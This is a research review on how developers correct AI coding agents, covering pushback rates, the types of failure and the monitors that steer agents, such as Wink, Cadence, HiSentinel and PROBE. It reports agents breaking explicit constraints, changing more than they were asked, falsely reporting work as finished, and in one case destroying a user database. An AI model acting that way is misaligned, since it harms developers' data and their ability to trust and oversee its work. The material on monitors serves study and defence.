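Pushback is a broad category in this dataset. A fairly small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the prompts. It was instructed to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the user had only changed their mind. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model was right 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back. If a fifth of its labels are wrong, all in the same direction, the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably closer to the published one.

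The rate also depended on the kind of work. Users pushed back on 74% of prompts about the look and behaviour of user interfaces, perhaps because agents often can't see the result and people are particular about it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives much lower rates for Claude Code because it counts only interruptions. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. SWE-chat's rate for interruptions alone is similar to the new users' rate.

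*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted distinct problems instead of individual objections. It found 5.1 problems per 100 user messages in sessions with agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code. That is about a ninth of SWE-chat's pushback rate, even though many of the terminal sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat.

Much of this gap comes from the definitions. Tang and colleagues counted several objections to the same problem as one episode, and required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant.

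One session could produce all of these rates. Suppose the hotel's developer sends 20 prompts, interrupts the agent once, and complains nine times about the same broken calendar. The developer interrupts the agent in 5% of turns, and interrupts or pushes back in 50%. There is one distinct problem per 20 prompts, which is also 5%. The share of sessions with an intervention is 100%, because the only session has one.

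| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Interruptions and pushback | 50.2% of prompts |
| *SWE-chat* | Interruptions alone | 4.5% of turns |
| Anthropic | Interruptions alone | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced users |
| Tang and colleagues | Distinct problems that drew an objection | 5.1 per 100 user messages in a terminal, 13.2 in a code editor |
| Sohail and colleagues | Pull requests with any feedback to the agent | 42% of pull requests |

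Developers also discard code without comment. In SWE-chat's September release, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. Developers deleted or left out about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest themselves. In the April release, 44% survived. The increase doesn't establish that any one agent improved, because Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69% between the two releases.

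Developers may discard code for reasons other than its quality, such as when they only wanted an experiment. However, SWE-chat doesn't include sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, so the true survival rate may be lower than 59.4%.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues give the most detailed account of why developers object. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. Most of the logs don't record which model the agent used, although nearly all the SWE-chat sessions used Claude models.

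GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes where the developer's messages showed that something had gone wrong, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded the episodes that the quotations didn't support, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them to be genuine.

The episodes took seven main forms:

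| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
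| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes took more than one form.

The constraints that agents broke were often about how to work. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. These cases add to the earlier evidence that agents have particular trouble with standing instructions.

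In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, the developer's request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

These percentages cover only the problems that developers mentioned. A developer can fix a small bug in the editor without telling the agent, but has to say something to stop the agent from repeatedly breaking a rule. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to broken constraints, than the table suggests.

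Most of the episodes wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust but did no lasting damage. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, according to the developer, an agent changing a login system destroyed existing users' data, and its next attempt would have deleted the user database again. Severity was the hardest label for the model to judge, though, and it matched the human labels only 64% of the time.

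Developers gave similar reasons in Wu and colleagues' survey, which is more recent. They could choose several reasons for intervening:

- 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.
- 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach.
- 51% said it had changed more than they had asked.
- 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

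These are shares of developers, so they don't show how often each problem occurred. In a separate question, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so this problem was evidently still familiar to respondents in September 2026.

In the survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked wanted agents to check with them before departing from the original plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

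Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step alone, and in 5% the user's requirements had changed. The last two groups, 19% of interruptions, didn't require a mistake by the agent. Neither did some of the 32%, because that category includes context the user hadn't given.

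### Why the 91% figure is easy to misread

Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of visible resolutions required the developer to push back. The study doesn't measure how often agents correct their own errors, so the remaining 9% or so is not an estimate of that rate.

The first reason is that the figure covers only a small part of the data. Of the 16,118 episodes, 1,504 (9.33%) ended with a resolution that was visible in the log:

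| How the problem was resolved | Episodes | Share of visible resolutions | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after pushback | 1,376 | 91.49% | 8.5% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 5.52% | 0.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 45 | 2.99% | 0.3% |

In the other 14,614 episodes, the log didn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. Many may have been fixed, because developers are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it now works. Some developers will also have repaired the code by hand without mentioning it.

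The second, more fundamental reason is that the researchers included an episode only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent. If a test fails and the agent fixes its own code before replying, the developer usually has nothing to object to, so the error doesn't appear in the data.

The 91.49% can't be compared with recovery rates from benchmarks, such as the 87.0% that Snorkel reported for Claude Opus 4.5, because it leaves out errors that the agent repaired before the developer saw the work. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and repairs 90 of them before the developer sees the work. The developer objects to the other ten, and the agent fixes nine of those after the objection and one without further help. In a study of objections, 90% of the resolutions would count as needing pushback, although the agent repaired 91 of its 100 errors without help.

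The figure still shows that, among problems that reached the developer and whose outcome was logged, the developer usually had to ask for the repair. Faulty commands were a partial exception, as agents corrected about 20% of those themselves. A terminal normally prints an error message at once when a command is faulty, but nothing similar happens when an agent ignores a rule about how to work.

### Editor and terminal agents

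Developers objected more often per message to agents in code editors, such as Cursor, than to agents in terminals. They tend to work more closely with an editor agent and give a terminal agent larger jobs, which could explain some of the difference. About half of the terminal episodes involved an agent breaking a constraint, while complaints about faulty code were nearly three times as common in editors as in terminals.

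When terminal agents did cause damage, it was more likely than damage from editor agents to extend beyond the code being edited. Of the damaging episodes with terminal agents, 31% affected the wider project, for example by putting work on the wrong branch, compared with 13% for editor agents. Outside systems were affected in 8% of damaging episodes with terminal agents and 2% of those with editor agents.

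Most of the terminal sessions were recorded later, so newer models may explain some of the reduction in faulty code. The tasks and products also differed. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using logs from only one of their two sources, which had both kinds of session. The differences remained but were smaller, with broken constraints in 44.8% of the terminal episodes and 32.3% of the editor episodes.

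### Trouble that carries over

Problems also tended to recur within a project. A session had a 0.519 chance of containing a problem if the previous session in the same project had one, and a 0.336 chance if it did not.

An unresolved fault may carry over into the next session, but the same pattern would appear if some projects were harder than others or some developers quicker to complain. Suppose that half of all projects have problems in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and that no session affects the next. A session with a problem probably belongs to the first group, so the next session in that project is more likely to have a problem too. The chance of a problem would be 52% after a session with one and 34% after a session without, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues found.

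The recurrence of particular problems is more suggestive of one session's mistakes causing the next session's. Among pairs of sessions that both contained problems, the researchers found that a faulty command was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had one. An agent that uses commands meant for a different operating system will probably keep doing so until someone corrects its instructions. But that is a persistent feature of the project, so the errors could recur even if earlier mistakes didn't cause later ones.

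### Fewer objections, but more about rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the trend line for problems fell by about 12 per 100 user messages. Some of this fall probably came from the growing share of terminal sessions, which had fewer problems per message. But even a complete switch from editors to terminals would account for a fall of only about eight per 100 messages, based on the average rates for the two settings. Better agents are a likely reason for the rest, although developers may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

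Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, though they may not have become more frequent. For example, if developers raised 100 problems per 1,000 messages, including 30 broken constraints, and later raised only 40, including 20 broken constraints, the share of broken constraints would rise from 30% to 50% while their frequency fell by a third.

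The evidence is stronger for the rise in broken constraints than for the rise in inaccurate reports. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both editor and terminal sessions. The share of inaccurate reports rose significantly only when the researchers combined the two groups, so the growing number of terminal sessions may have contributed to that increase.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. This explanation fits Greenblatt's account of how agents learn to oversell their work. The logs alone aren't enough to test it, because most of them don't record which model was used.

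Rates of interruption and pushback in *SWE-chat* stayed about level from January to September 2026. Agents may still have improved over that period. Developers may have given better agents harder work, and people who are refining a design will keep asking for changes however good the agent is.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it almost twice as often per turn as new users did. Both groups had access to the same product, so the agent probably wasn't simply worse for experienced users. They may have given it harder tasks, though, which Anthropic acknowledges could explain part of the difference.

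Anthropic's main explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can stop a bad action before it starts, but those who let the agent run have to stop it while it is working. Part of this shift may have occurred because Claude Code at the time asked for approval until the user changed the default setting.

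The length of a turn could also affect how often developers intervene, because a longer turn gives them more to object to and more time to step in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent in sessions with novices and about 12 in sessions with experts.

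If new users' turns had five actions each, interrupting 5% of them would mean one interruption per 100 actions. If experienced users' turns had 12, interrupting 9% of them would mean only 0.75 per 100 actions. Experienced users would then interrupt nearly twice as often per turn but a quarter less often per action. This is only an illustration, because the study of expertise measured how well people understood the task, not how long they had used Claude Code. A senior programmer using an unfamiliar language could count as a novice, and an accountant automating a familiar calculation could count as an expert.

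Anthropic also found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Many of the objections from Wu and colleagues' respondents were likewise about the direction or scope of the work. Users can have good reason to redirect an agent even when its code is sound.

Knowledge of the task seems to help people rescue a session. In sessions that had run into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, while people at every other level of expertise abandoned 5–7%. These comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value and several other differences between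 sessions.

The results may still overstate the benefit of expertise. Claude judged each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. People whose corrections worked would tend to look more expert. The study also can't show whether experts correct agents more often, because those corrections helped determine who counted as an expert.

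Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff were presumably gaining experience, but the models and the product were also improving. The fall doesn't contradict the higher rate per turn among experienced users, because interventions per session could fall even as the rate per turn rose if sessions came to have fewer turns.

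A survey by Wu and colleagues also supports the idea that developers have their own styles of supervision. They asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between the kinds of work. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so a developer's general style was far from the only influence.

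Agents' abilities still affect how much correction they need. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned recorded sessions into 109 tasks and had a simulated user guide seven models through them. Models that performed worse needed considerably more correction. Using a simulated user removes most of the differences in how people supervise, so the result is good evidence that weaker agents cause more interventions. But the simulated user couldn't interrupt an agent mid-turn, so the experiment can't explain the rise from 5% to 9%.

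Differences in supervision are the better-supported explanation for that rise, mainly because automatic approval increased too. To test this directly, researchers could give new and experienced users the same tasks, model and approval settings, then count interruptions per action. They could also let a copy of each interrupted run continue to see whether the agent would have corrected the problem without help.

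## What helps agents recover

A second program could do some of the correcting for the agent. It might tell the agent that something is wrong, explain the cause, steer it back to the plan, or stop it. A remedy that does one of these things may not do the others. For example, a failing test can show that a hotel's program miscounts nights without showing why.

### Noticing an error

The best evidence from everyday work comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use an in-house coding assistant. *Wink*, published in February 2026, describes a system of the same name that looks for four kinds of misbehaviour:

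| Misbehaviour | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Ignores a constraint that the user set | 16.0% |
| Failed tool calls | Keeps sending a tool invalid inputs | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits files unrelated to the task | 6.6% |
| Loops | Makes similar calls three or more times in a row | 5.2% |

A language model checked about 43,000 runs and flagged 29.2% of them for at least one problem, such as failing to follow instructions or getting into a loop. The newer models weren't better on every measure. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than those using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs against 18.7%) but got into loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

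In Wink, the harness sends the record of the run so far to a second model every few steps, and that model reads it while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds a problem, it writes a correction, which the harness adds to the agent's context without showing it to the user. In one run, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. The correction specified which tool to use and with what setting, and the agent followed it.

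Another model judged whether agents recovered in 10,554 runs that Wink had corrected. It judged that they recovered in 90.9% of runs with one correction and 79.1% of runs with several. A run counted as "recovered" if the agent made progress and didn't repeat the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps, whether or not the finished code was right. When people checked a small sample, about one in seven of the "recovered" labels was wrong.

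The 90.9% is also high partly because of how the researchers grouped the runs. If a correction fails, Wink often issues another, which moves the run into the other group. The rate across both groups was 85%.

In a 15-day experiment, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic. Developers in that half intervened 4.2% less often per session. Their agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

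These effects are real but much smaller than the recovery rates suggest. The averages include sessions that needed no correction, and developers sometimes step in because they have changed their minds, which no monitor can prevent. Many agents would probably also have recovered without Wink. Its designers noticed that some corrections arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem.

The Wink paper examined a sample of runs in which Wink detected a problem and sent the agent a correction, but the agent didn't recover. In 37% of these runs the agent ignored the correction, and in 22% it ended the task too early. Broken tools or editor faults accounted for 19%, and difficult merge conflicts for 11%. In the remaining 11%, the agent misjudged its own state.

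### Choosing when to interrupt

Because Wink works in the background, a correction can arrive several steps late. Three later systems check the agent's next step before the harness runs it:

- **LivePlan** uses ordinary code to look for warning signs, such as repeated actions, seven steps in a row on the same phase of the job, or an attempt to submit untested work. Only then does it ask a stronger model for advice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe it.
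- **Cadence** asks a model to review the run after five steps, then waits longer between reviews while things go well. If it finds serious trouble, it discards the agent's proposed step and makes it choose again. It comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*.
- **HiSentinel** has a very small model check every proposed action, then allow it, redirect the agent or pause for a person. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained it on past runs, using labels from GPT-5.5, which could see what happened after each action.

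All three raised the share of tasks that agents solved, though on different benchmarks:

| Monitor | Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, with GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 42.3% |
| Cadence, with GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| LivePlan, with GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| LivePlan, with MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% |
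| HiSentinel | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% |
| HiSentinel | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% |

The gains were much smaller for agents that did well alone. Stronger agents leave fewer failures to fix and have less to learn from the monitor. GPT-5.2 may also be a better programmer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Cadence study doesn't show how many of the tasks GPT-5.2 would have solved by itself.

HiSentinel's monitor helped agents far larger than itself, which is evidence against what LivePlan argues, that an adviser no more capable than the agent has nothing to add. The monitor helped because it was trained. When an untrained model of the same size reviewed Qwen3-Coder's work every five steps, the agent solved 20% of the tasks instead of 30%.

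HiSentinel's main test had only 50 tasks, however, so the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was three tasks. In another test, a technical shortcut that should have left the monitor's decisions unchanged altered a few of them, and the agent using Qwen3-Coder solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

Small trained monitors also did well in *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), raising six agents' scores by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. But when HiSentinel's designers tested the version Gandhi and colleagues released, it lowered Qwen3-Coder's score from 30% to 28%. That version may have lacked the second stage of training.

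Fixed rules can't catch every error. When Wang, Ye and colleagues tested LivePlan, 35 of its 152 failed runs never triggered a rule. In these runs, the agent typically worked on the wrong code or fixed only part of the problem. Like many loops caused by a wrong diagnosis, these mistakes produce no obvious repetition.

Frequent interruptions can do harm. Of HiSentinel's 242 interventions with Qwen3-Coder, the researchers judged 109 helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The untrained reviewer intervened 284 times, and only three of those interventions were helpful. With that reviewer, the agent solved one task it had failed alone but failed six it had solved alone. *AgentTether* (2026) tries to limit such damage by spacing out its corrections and choosing the least disruptive one available.

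Monitors also cost money. Gandhi and colleagues found that using Claude Opus 4.6 to advise an agent running Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 8.8% to 26.8% and its cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28. LivePlan's adviser cost $0.01 to $0.06 per task. HiSentinel increased the text processed per task by more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Diagnosing a failed run

PROBE starts after a run has failed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debugging the Debuggers*, designed it to turn the records of one attempt into guidance for the next:

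1. It collects the tool calls, error messages, test results and other signals from the failed run.
2. It looks for unusual or repeated events and groups those that concern the same problem.
3. A language model uses this evidence to name the cause of the failure and the agent's mistake.
4. Fixed rules reject any diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support or the agent can't act on.
5. The next attempt receives a short note saying what to revisit, what to do, how to check the result, and what must be true before it stops.

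In one run, an agent had to repair an online service whose registration page had stopped working. PROBE found that the service was sending requests to the wrong port, and that the agent had submitted its work without checking that registration worked. The note contained instructions for the next attempt: compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, try to register, and submit only if registration works.

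The researchers tested PROBE on 257 failed runs from three benchmarks covering software repair, office workflows and cloud services. The agent used Qwen3.5-Plus, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the diagnoses. Each task got one more attempt:

| What the next attempt received | Correct diagnosis | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evaluator's verdict | – | 2.3% |
| The verdict and a summary of the run (two versions) | 14.8% and 21.8% | 9.3% in both |
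| PROBE's guidance | 65.4% | 21.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the summaries, so PROBE's advantage over them must come from how it organises and filters the evidence. The comparison with the bare verdict is harder to interpret, because the agent given only the verdict got no help from a second model.

The diagnosis score is less impressive than it looks. Human reviewers assigned each case one of six broad causes, and a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched theirs. The most common cause was insufficient checking, with 83 cases, and PROBE identified 81 of them. It got only half of the other 174 right. PROBE would produce this pattern if it tended to choose insufficient checking whenever the cause was unclear.

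Agents often failed to recover even after a correct diagnosis. PROBE correctly diagnosed 168 failures, but the agent recovered only 56 tasks. It recovered 6% of the time when it had mishandled a failing tool, perhaps because it needed a new strategy rather than a small correction. It recovered in 15 of the 35 cases (43%) where it had gone wrong while preparing or submitting its work. PROBE diagnosed only 12 of those 35 correctly, so some of its guidance worked despite a wrong diagnosis.

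PROBE typically took three and a half minutes to produce its guidance, which was short. A bigger limitation is that someone or something must first establish that the run failed, as the benchmark did in the study. In ordinary work, an agent's false report of success wouldn't trigger PROBE. The study also couldn't measure harm from bad guidance, because only failed runs got a second attempt. Microsoft has built a prototype that attaches PROBE to agents that diagnose faults in its online services, but hasn't reported whether the prototype saves engineers time.

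### Returning to the plan

LivePlan uses rules to check a run against the harness's plan for fixing bugs. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of finished runs with a serious fault, such as a skipped phase or repeated loops, fell from 55.6% to 34.4% with LivePlan. Some decrease was inevitable because LivePlan blocks those actions, but agents also solved more tasks.

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a model to notice when an agent was losing sight of its goal. After each step, this "steering agent" makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene. Only if the answer is yes does it reason at length and write a message to the working agent.

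To train it, the researchers restarted runs from many points, sometimes with a message from the steering agent and sometimes without. Let *b* be the average score without a message, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ the average scores after *n* different messages. The priority of stepping in at that point is the average size of the change:

priority = (|*R*₁ − *b*| + … + |*R*ₙ − *b*|) / *n*

Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time without a message, and 70%, 50% and 10% of the time after three different ones. The success rate changes by 30, 10 and 30 points, so the priority is the average, about 23 points. Harmful messages raise the priority as much as helpful ones because the quick judgement is trained only to identify where a message matters. A separate part of the training rewards messages that improve the result.

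The working agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The steering agent used the stronger Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Qwen3-8B write a plan in advance or review the answer afterwards:

| Help from Qwen3-8B | Change in score, untrained | Change in score, trained |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in advance | +1.0 points | +3.2 points |
| A review afterwards | −1.1 points | +2.2 points |
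| Steering during the run | +1.8 points | +6.7 points |

Steering worked best, and training more than tripled its benefit with only about one steering message per task. Steering also helped agents built on three other models. In a team of five agents, however, untrained steering lowered the score, by up to 7.1 points when used at every handover.

These results may not carry over to coding, because the study tested only search questions and small, older models. A coding agent can also damage files in ways a search agent can't. In the study's main example of drift, the agent kept searching for a film after finding the actress it needed, which is closer to a loop than to abandoning the goal.

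### Stopping

Agents sometimes need to stop before they do damage or claim success too early. In one of Cadence's runs, an agent had to fix how the web framework Django deletes records. Django has a standard way to do this and a faster way for simple records, and the agent had changed the code for the wrong one. Cadence blocked the submission and pointed the agent to the other code, and the agent then solved the task.

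Pausing to ask a person helps when the agent lacks information. HiSentinel raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate from 23% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 58% to 61%, on 100 tasks from which the benchmark's designers had removed important details. These figures include the effects of HiSentinel's other corrections, so they don't show how much the pauses contributed. They also leave out the time a developer would spend answering.

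Deciding when to abandon a run is hard because monitors give only weak early warning of failure. Limits on time, cost or repeated repairs are cruder, but they cap the waste. *Loop Engineering* (Gibbs, 2026), a guide to developing software with AI, recommends stopping rules that the agent can't override, but states that it reports no measured savings.

### What common practice can claim

Developers already use simpler remedies. Researchers have tested parts of each, but other parts are still mainly advice:

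| Practice | Tested | Still mainly advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Working with, without or with an altered plan | Having a developer approve the plan first |
| Small tasks | Having the harness hand out parts of a plan in order | How small each task should be |
| Automatic tests | Removing the testing phase from a plan | Keeping tests where the agent can't change them |
| Separate reviewer | Monitoring during a run, or reviewing afterwards | Choosing a reviewer from another AI company |
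| Fresh session | Restarting with or without the earlier edits and advice | Restarting when corrections stop changing the agent's approach |

The evidence that **written plans** help is fairly good. Liu and colleagues found that agents did better with a standard plan and better still with regular reminders of it. But adding sensible early phases to the plan sometimes lowered performance, particularly if those phases didn't suit the model's usual way of working.

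The evidence for giving agents **small tasks** is weaker. Oota and colleagues' agents did better when the harness assigned the parts of a job in order, but that harness also differed in other ways. The founder of iximiuz Labs found that Claude Code fixed flaws well when given them one at a time and badly when given a long list, but this is one person's experience.

**Automatic tests** help an agent notice the errors they cover. Insufficient checking was the most common cause of failure in PROBE's 257 runs, so more checking would probably help, but it won't reveal that the agent missed a requirement nobody thought to test.

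Results for **separate reviewers** are mixed. Shen, Gong and colleagues' untrained reviewer made answers slightly worse, and a reviewer in one team of agents kept rejecting answers that were already good enough. Luu had more success with independent agents re-checking suspected bugs, perhaps because each agent had to check one specific claim.

A **fresh session** helps only if it has a better starting point than the last one. PROBE's agent recovered just 6 of 257 tasks when it retried with only the evaluator's verdict. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested SAGE, a system in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. Agents using DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5 solved fewer tasks with SAGE than with no help, but the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more. One plan called for editing a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking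 for the file. Earlier experiments had better results when the new session kept the previous session's edits but not its conversation.

### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

A supervising model may misunderstand the task in the same way as the agent. Suppose the agent and the supervisor each misread one task in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread about one task in 25. If they always misread the same tasks in the same way, both will misread one task in five, and the supervisor will approve every misreading.

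The actual overlap is unknown, but supervisors do make mistakes. Across 284 of Cadence's failed runs, the monitor misdiagnosed the cause in 26.8%, gave poor advice despite a correct diagnosis in 22.9%, and gave good advice that the agent only partly followed in 39.4%. The agent ignored the advice entirely in only 2.8%, whereas Wink's designers saw this problem often.

Using a different model as the supervisor may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. The supervisor usually reads the agent's own account of the work, and the two models may have learned similar habits. In one test of regular reviews, the agent had the faulty code open when the supervisor concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug yet. The agent kept exploring for another five steps and never solved the task.

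A supervisor is more useful when it has evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation, such as a test someone else wrote or an answer from the user. If the hotel's agent has misread the 48-hour rule for changing a booking, another model may well misread it too. A developer's example of a booking change the program should refuse would expose the mistake.

### Does the work disappear or just move?

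Someone has to write the rules, investigate the alarms and read the reports, and even Meiklejohn's 52 guardrails didn't stop the false reports of success. The work can still be worthwhile if a check is reusable. If a script takes half an hour to write and each use saves a five-minute correction, then after six uses it has saved as much time as it took to write.

Gibbs argues that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to review, citing figures from the analytics company Faros that link heavy use of AI to 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer review times. But this correlation doesn't show that automatic checks cause the extra review work, and some checks may reduce it.

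The benchmark studies count solved tasks and tokens, so they can't settle whether monitors save people time. Wink's experiment is the most direct evidence that a monitor can reduce the need for human correction, with a reduction of 4.2%. That figure leaves out the effort of building and maintaining the system. Some of Wink's corrections also led the agent to stop and ask the developer a question, which kept the agent on track but added to the developer's work.

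## Unattended runs and the case that better models will solve the problem

Developers might need fewer checks if the models themselves became more reliable. The argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. Newer models make fewer errors per step.
2. They also repair more of the errors they make.
3. The jobs that people give agents don't grow fast enough to cancel these gains.
4. People will therefore need to step in less and less often.

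If this is right, developers will eventually be able to leave agents on long unattended runs, with nobody checking the work along the way.

### How fast agents are improving

METR's time horizons are the best evidence of progress. To estimate them, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *L* is the time the task takes a human expert, and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A larger *β* means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

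| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in early 2025, was seven months. The update adds much longer tasks, so METR's May warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to an older set of tasks. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

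The horizon estimates for individual models are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The rate of improvement is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the doubling time could be wrong too if METR's human experts were stronger on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

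Doubling the length of task an AI can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task taking a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one taking 2 minutes, so some of the early progress was easier than it looked. The gains in the table all came above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

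### Fewer errors or better repairs?

An agent can finish longer tasks by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them, and the horizon measures only the combined effect. The horizon also reflects improvements to the harness, since METR chooses a suitable one for each model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete.

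In early 2025, METR attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It had labelled failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a reasoning model from 2024:

| Why the run failed | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
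| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model had almost stopped repeating failed actions, but it gave up early twice as often. The samples were small, and both models are now far out of date. Still, Vanik complained in 2026 that agents stopped early, so the problem outlasted the models in the table.

Recovery may also be improving more slowly than overall success. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that stronger agents were only modestly better at noticing errors unprompted. The evidence that agents complete longer tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better at catching their own mistakes.

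### What success half the time means

A horizon of a working week describes how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human experts were new to each task, so METR compares them to freelancers or new hires. Someone who already knew the project might need much less than a week.

On tasks at its 50% horizon, an agent fails half the time. It can still be very useful if a dependable test can reject the failures. If nobody checks the work, and the agent reports success either way, the developer can't tell which results are correct.

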